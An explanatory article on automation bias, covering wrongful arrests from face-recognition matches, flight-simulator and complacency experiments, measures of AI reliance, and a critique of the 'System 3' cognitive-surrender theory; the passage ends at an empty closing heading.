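# Automation bias and the "System 3" proposal: how AI advice improves or degrades human decisions

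## Basic ideas: intuition, deliberation and reliance on advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early research used simulated cockpits, where computers had taken over monitoring that pilots used to do themselves. The bias is now also a concern in hospitals, courts, police stations and conversations with chatbots. In January 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School proposed that AI has become a third mode of thought, "System 3", whose answers people often adopt with little scrutiny. Machine advice is often right, so people who ignore it also make mistakes.

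### A wrongful arrest and two kinds of error

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driving licence looked fake and refused, but cameras had recorded his face. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account in the Spanish-language legal press, follows the later plaintiff's version of what happened next. A detective ran a still from the footage through a facial recognition system, which returned a police mugshot and a Facebook profile under another name. He accepted the mugshot as a match and identified the suspect as Alain Vizcay Osorio. Judging by the images in the court file, the two men had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. Officers in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, and he stayed in custody until he made bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped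 the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska on 30 August.

Osorio sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The police department's policy treated a match only as a lead. At this stage the judge assumes that Osorio's account is true, so nobody has yet proved what the detective did or thought. The detective stated in his sworn complaint that he had compared the mugshot with the video and that the men matched. He may well have made the comparison and seen what the software had led him to expect.

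US police have arrested at least 15 people on bad face matches since 2019, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count reported in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). One of them, Jalil Richardson, lived 400 miles from the crime, and time cards put him at work when it happened. The software had scored him as an 85 per cent match. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, denied that the match was the deciding factor, and investigators had also shown a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. In a suit over another of these arrests, the ACLU explains that such a line-up is a weak check because the software picks out people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent man it picks will resemble him too. Police then surround the innocent man's photograph with people who look like him rather than the culprit. A witness who chooses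 the face closest to the culprit's will therefore tend to choose the software's candidate, repeating its error.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. In the older psychological definition, the person relies on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence and checking it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, defines two kinds of error that result. A person commits an *error of commission* by acting on wrong machine advice, either without verifying it or despite contrary signs. By Osorio's account, his arrest was an error of this kind. A person commits an *error of omission* by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission are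 harder to spot afterwards because there is no record of a wrong message.

Skitka compared the two in an experiment with eighty undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

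Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent of them obeyed all six. Only one student obeyed none.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked. By subtraction, the aided students gave between five and six correct responses on the twelve events where the aid failed, and the unaided students gave nearly twelve. The participants were students earning course credit who had practised the task for ten minutes, so the exact rates can't be assumed to hold for airline crews. There is better evidence that both kinds of error occur. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental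 literature, also concluded that automation bias leads to both omissions and commissions when decision aids are imperfect.

### Intuition and deliberation

Explanations of why people behave this way, including the "System 3" proposal, often draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, effortless thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised these labels. In the standard version, System 1 runs by default and produces an answer, and System 2 engages only when something calls for it. Because deliberation takes effort and people try to limit their effort, they often keep the first answer.

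The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures how well people use deliberation to override a wrong intuition. It consists of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

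Puzzles like this are useful for research on AI advice because the experimenter knows both the right answer and the wrong one people are likely to give, and can have an AI recommend either. Shaw and Nave used them to study what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that there is little support for the assumption that intuition cannot produce the correct answer to puzzles like those in the CRT. He calls this assumption exclusivity. It underlies the natural reading of a CRT score as a measure of who deliberated, in which ten cents is the System 1 answer and five cents is the System 2 correction. Older evidence did support exclusivity, since people who answer correctly tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure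 lowers accuracy. But the effect of time pressure is modest. In one of the largest studies, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that constraints on deliberation cut accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62 to 52 per cent. If only deliberation could produce the right answers, accuracy should have fallen much further.

A more direct test asks people to answer twice, first as fast as they can and then with as much time as they like. Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, describes how Bence Bago and De Neys did this with hundreds of participants. In one puzzle, participants judged whether a strong man drawn from a group of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers was more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. In one experiment participants had three seconds for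 the first answer, and in another they also had to hold a grid pattern in memory, meant to keep System 2 busy. About half the time people were wrong at first and stayed wrong. Deliberation corrected a wrong first answer in only about 10 per cent of cases, while in around 30 per cent the fast answer was already right. So roughly three out of four people who were right after deliberating had been right from the start.

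A defender of the old view can reply that people managed some quick deliberation before the deadline. De Neys grants that nobody can rule this out, because the theory gives no threshold, in seconds or in mental load, at which intuition ends. He also grants that deliberation sometimes corrects a mistake, but he denies that people usually reach the right answer this way. People who get the puzzles wrong provide further evidence for his view. They tend to take longer and feel less confident on puzzles with a built-in trap than on matched puzzles without one, as if they had partly registered the correct answer. Some studies have failed to find this difference.

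In some cases, it is easy to see what triggers deliberation. People have to think when they have no hunch about an unfamiliar problem, or when something has just contradicted their expectations. The trigger is harder to explain when they already have a hunch and get no feedback, as when they read a plausible answer on a screen. The traditional explanation is that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when the two conflict. De Neys points out that this is circular, because System 2 could notice the conflict only if it had already worked out its own answer. Some theorists proposed a separate monitor, which they also called System 3, though it is unrelated to Shaw and Nave's. This is still circular, because the monitor needs System 2's answer to detect a conflict. Another proposal has both systems running all the time, which removes the need for a trigger but wastes the effort that fast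 thinking is supposed to save.

Bago and De Neys suggested that intuition can produce the logical answer as well as the tempting one. In their account, when one answer is much stronger, the person feels sure and stops there. When the two are close in strength, the person feels less sure, which prompts them to reconsider. Their data gave this some support, since participants who felt less sure of a first answer spent longer on the second and changed their answer more often.

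If that account is right, AI advice that contradicts a person's hunch might create the doubt that starts deliberation, while advice that agrees with a wrong hunch might lead the person to settle on it too soon. This is an inference from the theory, not a result, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research consistent with it, in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

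### What counts as reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* follows a common distinction between trust, which is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. The two do not always match. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid alerted them to events about 81 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

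To measure reliance, researchers usually have people answer first, show them the advice, and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up with 46 lay participants, who decided from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The study sorted the results into four outcomes, using a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues. In the table's example, the patient actually has influenza.

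| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (influenza) | Wrong (dengue) | Stays with influenza | Correct self-reliance |
| Right (influenza) | Wrong (dengue) | Switches to dengue | Over-reliance |
| Wrong (dengue) | Right (influenza) | Switches to influenza | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong (dengue) | Right (influenza) | Stays with dengue | Incorrect self-reliance |

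Researchers use these four counts to compute separate ratios for each kind of mistake. The scheme defines over-reliance more narrowly than ordinary usage, which also covers people who follow wrong advice without first forming their own answer, as the detective in Kentucky may have done. The table also has no row for cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers, which can happen when there are three diseases to choose from.

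Nor has it a row for cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice are the same. The omission is deliberate. A participant who thinks "influenza", reads "influenza" and answers "influenza" may have leaned on the machine or ignored it entirely, and the record would look identical. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) writes this restriction into the definition itself. The level of reliance is

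Pr[*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>],

the probability that the decision-maker's choice *a* is the AI's recommendation, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the human one.

Suppose two doctors each read 100 scans, and both end up agreeing with the AI on 92 of them. The first doctor had reached the AI's verdict alone on 90 scans and switched to it on 2 of the other 10. The second had reached it alone on only 20 and switched on 72 of the other 80. They seem to rely on the AI equally, but the first adopted its verdict in 20 per cent of the initial disagreements and the second in 90 per cent.

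Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down what they think before they see a machine's advice. This makes the Jacksonville sheriff's denial hard to test. When officers arrest a man after a face match, they may have deferred to the software, or they might have settled on the same man anyway. Without a record of their earlier judgement, an outsider has to argue from the quality of the other evidence.

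### Under-reliance

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, notes that older writing on automation calls the resulting failures "disuse". Most researchers now aim for appropriate reliance, which lies between the two errors. A later review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), adopts a definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who follows every recommendation, or none, does not meet that standard.

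For some years psychologists worried more about under-reliance, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named *algorithm aversion* in 2015. They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*. Lay people making numerical estimates moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person.

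The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and his colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the model err, whereas Logg's participants took advice without having watched the algorithm fail. Both papers predate conversational AI, so they are better evidence that reliance changes with circumstances than evidence of how people treat chatbots today.

People seem less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective questions, according to work that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites. Von Felten and colleagues point to research in which people who overestimated their skill tended to under-rely on AI when they were themselves mistaken. They also conjecture that changing an answer takes more mental effort than keeping it. If so, the tendency to save effort, which dual-process theorists blame for hasty answers, could also lead people to turn down good advice,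 at least when they have already committed to an answer.

Teaching people to distrust automation in general would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias. A student in Skitka's simulator who ignored the aid would not have been misled by any of its twelve failures, but would have given about five fewer correct responses than students who had the aid, judging by the group that had none.

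## How automation bias arises

The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they had reliable gauges on the same screen. Researchers have proposed several causes for this behaviour. People may be saving effort, treating the machine as an authority, or dividing their attention between tasks. They may have learned from a long run of correct output that checking is not worth the effort, and they may feel less responsible for a result that a machine helped to produce. All five causes could operate at once, and few experiments have measured any of them directly.

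### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Professionals make the same errors, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on simulated flights by 25 pilots of highly automated airliners. The automation sometimes silently failed to carry out a change, such as a new altitude or heading, and the pilots missed a little over half of these failures. A cockpit message also announced an engine fire while the engine's instruments read normal, and every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

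When the pilots later described how they had decided, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had never appeared. This makes it hard to find the cause by asking people, because a pilot who never looked at the instruments and one who misread them could sincerely give the same account.

Each pilot faced only one false fire warning, so we cannot infer from the result how often pilots fall for such warnings. Pilots also train to treat fire as urgent, and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, so some of them may have thought it safer to risk shutting down a healthy engine than to risk ignoring a real fire.

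### Saving effort or deferring to the machine

People may follow a wrong instruction from a machine because they save effort by not checking the other instruments, or because they check them and defer to the machine anyway. Skitka tried to tell these explanations apart by giving written scenarios to three groups of students, 200 in total. In the first scenario, the student is a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The on-board computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied the distance to the nearest airport and how often the computer and the gauges were right (50, 80 or 90 per cent). The other scenarios concerned an overheating car and a nuclear reactor.

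Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Since the stated reliabilities balanced out across the choices, a group with no preference should average zero. The three groups averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

Reliability clearly influenced the students' choices, and in the aircraft scenario most of them went with whichever source had the better stated record. The preference for the computer disappeared once the gauge readings were in plain view, so Skitka inferred that people in the simulator had acted without checking the gauges. This supports the idea that people were saving effort over the idea that they were deferring to the computer's authority. The support is weaker than it seems, because the scenarios gave reliability as a percentage, so the students didn't need to rely on a general belief about computers. The written scenarios also removed the joystick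 task and the time pressure along with the effort of checking, so they can't separate people who were saving effort from people who were too busy. The average preference was zero, but in the aircraft scenario the students formed two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

Some of what looks like deference to a machine may also be a preference for acting on a warning, whatever its source. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it signalled a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when they did (−0.38). In the car scenario, students also tended to believe whichever source signalled them to stop, provided that stopping was safe. The simulator aid's errors were typically false prompts to act, as was the false fire message.

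There is little direct evidence that the aid saved students effort, and researchers infer this from the pattern of errors. Students with the aid found the simulator task as hard, and reported trying as hard, as students without it. They also did no better at keeping the moving target centred, though they might have if the aid had freed their attention.

Some evidence for deference comes from a questionnaire that 39 students answered after a session using the aid. Those who believed that following the aid made them more accurate also tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Because the students answered afterward, their belief may have grown out of the habit of following the aid. The belief was also partly true, since the aid did raise accuracy overall.

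### Busy operators and steady machines

Human-factors researchers use *complacency* to mean poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to missing advice and automation bias to incorrect advice. By the definitions used so far, complacency is one cause of errors of omission.

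In the classic demonstration, from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran two experiments with 40 people in all. In the first, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine instruments for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a fixed share of malfunctions, either about 56 or about 88 per cent. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

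People whose automated routine had constant accuracy detected about a third of its failures, while those whose routine varied in accuracy detected about four fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. High accuracy alone can't explain the result, because the constant group included people whose routine stayed at the lower accuracy level. People seem to monitor a machine less closely when its accuracy doesn't change, even if that accuracy is mediocre.

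In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. So steady reliability impaired monitoring only when people had other work to do. A student who is also operating a joystick has to take attention from something, and a machine that seems to be working well is an obvious choice.

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton attribute the problem to too little work rather than too much. They propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit the demands of the task, so automation that leaves someone with little to do also leaves them with less attention to give. This is hard to reconcile with the single-task experiment, where participants monitored efficiently although they had the least to do. The proposal may still hold on a long, quiet flight, where low demand lasts longer than in a half-hour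 laboratory session.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that operators can miss failures without being complacent, because even someone who divides attention between instruments in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than they should have. Eye-tracking comes closer to showing this than counting errors does. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, and made it fail to flag one. The controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

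Skitka's questionnaire also gives some support to the idea that people learn from the machine's record. Students who guessed that the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions, as expected if noticing failures makes people check more. However, Skitka interprets the correlations the opposite way, as showing that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. That interpretation does not fit the variable's label, so the finding is uncertain.

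*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates learning with a network of simple connected units. The model reproduces complacency, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the effect of occasionally handing control back to the operator. Learning is therefore a workable explanation, although a simulation can match human behaviour without working as people do.

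### From a reliable system to a missed error

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these findings in a single model, in which complacency and automation bias are both lapses of attention. For example, an operator at a chemical plant might have a diagnostic system that has been right for months. She tends to pay less attention to it because it is reliable and consistent, and because of her other duties, her fatigue and her general attitude to technology. She checks the raw readings less often, or looks at them without taking them in, and spends the time on other work.

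Nothing goes wrong, because the system is still right, and every unchecked success makes the next check seem less worthwhile. This feedback loop is at the centre of the model. Her picture of the plant also comes to depend on the system's display. If the system then fails to report a leaking valve, she misses the leak, which is an error of omission. If it identifies the wrong valve and she closes that one, she commits an error of commission. If she notices the failure, she trusts the system less and watches it more closely, at least for a time.

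The model also covers people who look at the evidence and still miss what it means. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Manzey and his colleagues found that some participants who accepted a false diagnosis had called up all the readings they needed to reject it. Failure to check, which Skitka inferred from her scenarios, is therefore not the only cause of errors of commission. An operator can check the readings and see what she expects to see, much as the pilots remembered cues that had never been there.

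The same feedback loop explains why people may be less likely to catch the rare failures of a more reliable aid. Suppose that a check takes 20 seconds and a missed error takes ten minutes to repair. If one output in 20 is wrong, each check saves an average of 30 seconds of repair time, which is more than the check takes. If one in 100 is wrong, each check saves an average of only six seconds, so an operator who cares only about time should stop checking.

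An operator may relax as a machine improves, which can cancel the benefit of the improvement. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in a thousand outputs and its operator catches 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. An improved version makes 20 errors, but the operator has relaxed and catches only a quarter of them, so 15 get through. These numbers are invented, and the improved system would let fewer errors through if the operator still caught more than half of them. The example shows only that a machine's accuracy does not determine the accuracy of the person and the machine together.

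People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for them. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. They had no automated aid, so trust in a machine cannot explain the difference.

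People can also learn from a machine's record to ignore it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are likely when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in 1 per cent of normal hours, then 100,000 hours will produce 99 real alarms and 999 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real, so staff may stop answering them. Like the complacent operator, they are learning from experience, but the result is under-reliance.

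Parasuraman and Riley added a third term, *abuse*, for the practice of automating whatever can be automated and leaving people with the remaining tasks, which often include watching a reliable machine for rare failures. On this view, the designers or managers who gave the operator this job are partly to blame for her lapses.

### Feeling less responsible

A sense of shared responsibility correlated more strongly with errors of commission than any other attitude in Skitka's questionnaire. Students who agreed that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But a student who had stopped watching the gauges might agree with that statement simply because it described what had happened, so the questionnaire can't be used to determine whether feeling less responsible came before the errors.

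In another experiment, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew it in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared the duty of monitoring. Two people might catch more errors than one, or each might leave the monitoring to the other. The number of errors did not differ significantly between pairs and solo pilots. The two effects may have cancelled each other out, or the co-pilots may have been too busy to help, since they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

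Holding people accountable for their performance has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have been the cause, since conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. In an experiment with students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, participants held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. It is unclear why this worked with students and not with pilots, though airline pilots presumably feel accountable already.

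### What carries over to chatbots

The decline in monitoring over 20 minutes has no close counterpart in an ordinary chatbot conversation, because the user asks questions and reads answers instead of watching for a malfunction. That decline matters more when a person supervises an AI agent that works on its own for long stretches. Users can also make errors of omission with a single answer. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to find the problems in a contract and receives a list of three may not look for a fourth.

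The temptation to save effort should carry over easily to chatbots, and may be stronger there. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right. A person who asks a chatbot about tax law has to find and understand other sources to check the answer. This also makes it harder to define when accepting an unchecked answer is an error, because doing so may be reasonable if checking would take an hour.

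*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants worked in steps, typically giving their own answers before seeing the AI's advice. Asking for people's answers first makes it hard to tell whether they would have skipped the thinking if they had had the advice from the start.

According to the same review, complacency or automation bias triggers a belief that the system is superior, and this belief is linked to over-reliance. This explanation is partly circular, since automation bias is the behaviour that needs explaining. Romeo and colleagues, in a 2025 review that it summarises, point to users' expertise, their knowledge of AI and the explanations they receive. These factors may well change how much people rely on AI, but they do not show what happens in a user's mind when they accept a wrong answer.

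Workload also matters with chatbots when the user is busy or in a hurry, which Shaw and Nave tested with a time limit. It is harder to judge whether responsibility works the same way. An airline installs the aid in a cockpit, but a chatbot's user often decides to consult it and can ask again. That might make people feel more responsible for the answer, or let them feel that they have done their duty by asking, and correlations from a 1990s simulator aren't enough to show which.

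People seem to learn from an AI agent's record too, provided they find out when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on language models. In one phase, an agent could answer for its team before anyone saw the answer, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could mute an agent they distrusted, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did. Compared with an ideal policy that knew every outcome in advance, 73 per cent of muting decisions came too late. Another 18 per cent came too early, by almost ten questions on average, so under-reliance was rarer but more extreme.

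These players saw the agents' mistakes within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date may never learn that the answer was wrong, and will remember each unnoticed error as a correct answer. A chatbot's accuracy also varies by subject. Variation kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, but it can only do so if they notice it.

Explanations and confidence scores could make people defer to an AI more, or they could help people check its advice. In a second phase of the tournament, teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two agents, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. By the researchers' count, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. Under-reliance was therefore the more common error when teams could read and discuss the advice. The players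 were experts who had already committed to an answer, which may have made them more stubborn than most users. They also had good reason to be cautious, because relying on the agents' confidence scores was little better than guessing when people and AI disagreed.

Cockpit aids usually gave one verdict, but these teams heard from two AI agents that could contradict each other. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If so, the teams were relying on one agent's mistake when they rejected the other's correct answer, and counting these cases only as under-reliance leaves out their reliance on the mistake.

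## The System 3 proposal and the rival accounts

The explanations of automation bias so far treat the machine as an outside source that people check or fail to check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) argues that this no longer fits someone who reasons with an AI assistant at hand, and proposes that psychologists count AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. Four researchers with a competing account replied in June 2026 that much of what the theory describes is ordinary deference to a confident source, and that it misses how AI affects people who never ask it anything.

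### What makes AI a "system"

Shaw and Nave say that dual-process theorists, despite their disagreements, all assume thinking happens inside the brain. They call this the "brain-bound cognition assumption". On that assumption, a calculator or a cockpit warning can only give a thinker information, and whatever the thinker does with it is still System 1 or System 2. This leaves no place for the choices many people now make daily about whether to hand a question to an AI and whether to accept or override its answer. Shaw and Nave also point to endoscopy research in which doctors who had relied on AI seemed to get worse at working without it.

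The charge is a little unfair. A theory of what goes on in people's heads can allow for things going on outside them, and a dual-process theorist could say that the endoscopists had simply lost practice. But dual-process theory doesn't explain when people delegate their thinking. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory is meant to explain this.

Shaw and Nave define System 3 by four properties. It is *external*, because it runs on computers outside the nervous system and people cannot inspect it by introspection. It is *automated*, because algorithms do the work. It is *data-driven*, so its accuracy depends on its data, including any gaps and biases. And it is *dynamic*, because it responds in real time to input from people and their surroundings. An encyclopaedia doesn't qualify because it isn't dynamic, and a human adviser, though external and responsive, isn't automated. Chatbots have all four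 properties, but so do recommender systems and navigation apps, both of which Shaw and Nave mention, so the definition covers much more than the chatbot in their experiments.

Shaw and Nave also describe System 3's output as free of emotion and "nonpartisan", provided that its developers have trained it well. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), the interviewer, Teddy Downey, asked how anyone could know that a model was well trained. Nave conceded that no one could. Shaw answered that the theory concerns what the technology could be, not ChatGPT or any other current product. Part of the definition therefore describes an ideal system, but the experiments tested one existing product with its own faults.

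### One decision, six routes

Tri-System Theory describes several routes from a problem (the "stimulus") to a response. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to buy a railcard. It costs £35 and takes a third off her fares for a year, and she expects to make four trips at £24 each. The card would save her £32 of the £96 she would otherwise pay, leaving her £3 worse off. In the table, a chatbot wrongly recommends the card whenever she asks for its verdict.

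| Route | Path | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Stimulus → System 1 → response | A third off sounds like a bargain, so she buys the card. |
| Deliberation | Stimulus → System 1 → doubt → System 2 → response | The price makes her hesitate. She does the sum and keeps her money. |
| Offloading | Stimulus → System 1 or 2 → System 3 → System 1 or 2 → response | She decides to compare the saving with the price, has a chatbot look up and total the fares, and makes the comparison herself. |
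| Surrender | Stimulus → System 1, briefly → System 3 → response | She asks the chatbot whether to buy the card, reads that she should, and buys it. |
| Hybrid | Various loops between the systems | She reads the same advice, does the sum, and overrides the chatbot. |
| Autopilot | Stimulus → System 3 → response | An AI agent that manages her travel buys the card before she has considered it. |

The hybrid category groups together quite different processes. A person may check an answer before adopting it, or accept it and then invent reasons for it. The category also includes slow changes in intuition, as when a year of asking a chatbot about discounts alters which offers feel like bargains.

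The routes describe how a person reaches a decision, and each can end well or badly. Someone who saw only the purchase could not tell whether the woman had followed a hunch or surrendered to the chatbot. If the chatbot had advised against the card, surrendering would have saved her £3.

Shaw and Nave write that on autopilot, one of the six routes, the stimulus never enters the brain. That can't be literally true of someone who reads a chatbot's answer and copies it into a box. It could be true of the woman whose agent bought the railcard, but then her only decision was to give the agent permission beforehand.

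The theory also inherits a problem from dual-process theory. On the deliberation route, a person starts to think when something signals conflict or doubt, and De Neys complained that the usual explanation of this signal is circular. Shaw and Nave put the same kind of monitor between the person and the AI. But they explain surrender by saying that fluent, confident output weakens the signals that would normally prompt someone to think again. This explanation would work just as well on Bago and De Neys's account, since a confident paragraph from a chatbot might make one answer feel so much stronger than the others that the person stops there.

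### Surrender, offloading and automation bias

In *cognitive offloading*, a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning, whereas in *cognitive surrender* the person gives up that control. The distinction is hard to apply to satellite navigation. Shaw and Nave first list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the habits that reflect surrender, and later give using GPS as their example of offloading. Both descriptions can be right, since one driver may glance at the map and judge the route while another follows every spoken instruction, so a researcher who wants to tell offloading from surrender needs evidence of what the driver was thinking.

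To separate surrender from offloading, Shaw and Nave took the trials on which a participant had consulted the AI and received a wrong answer. They counted a trial as surrender if the participant gave the same wrong answer, and as offloading if the participant overrode the AI and answered correctly. By this measure, nearly three quarters of the trials were surrender.

The measure can misclassify both people who follow the AI's wrong answer and people who reject it. Someone who works through the puzzle carefully and mistakenly agrees with the AI is counted as surrendering, though they have not. Some participants in Manzey's spacecraft experiments made a similar mistake. Someone who solves the puzzle alone and ignores the chatbot's wrong answer is counted as offloading, though the chatbot did none of the work.

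The share of surrender is also likely to be too high, because the assistant's errors were the tempting ones, such as ten cents for the ball. A participant who already thought "ten cents" and then read "ten cents" would count as having surrendered, when the AI had only agreed with them. The four-outcome scheme that von Felten and colleagues used leaves out such cases for this reason. But these cases can't account for the whole effect. Wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed with no AI, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

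The separation from automation bias is harder to defend. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission or commission, whereas surrender is "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence". One difference is that surrender includes accepting *correct* advice without scrutiny, which produces no error. But the older psychological definition of automation bias already covered a way of thinking as well as the errors it leads to. An error of commission that someone makes without checking is surrender to bad advice. Surrender excludes the errors people make after checking, and most errors of omission, because in those cases the machine gives no answer to adopt.

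It is also unclear whether surrender is a disposition or an event. In the table of routes, it happens on a single occasion, and the experiments measure it trial by trial. Accepting one AI answer to the bat-and-ball problem does not show that a person depends on AI in general, just as missing one gauge did not show that Skitka's students were complacent in general.

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". They think it may be the best policy where a statistical system outperforms people, as with risk assessment or very large amounts of data. Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said the next question to study is when surrender is adaptive.

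This concession again blurs the line between surrender and offloading. Suppose the woman with the railcard has checked the chatbot's arithmetic twenty times, found no mistakes, and accepts its twenty-first answer unchecked. Judged by how she reached the answer, she has surrendered, but she also has good evidence for trusting it, and Shaw and Nave describe offloading as "strategic" delegation. Shaw himself describes people sliding from offloading into surrender. They delegate a task that AI does well, such as coding, and the success leads them to rely on it for mental health or writing a book, where its accuracy may be quite different. On that description, carrying trust from one subject to another matters more than failing to check a particular answer.

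### AI that acts before anyone asks

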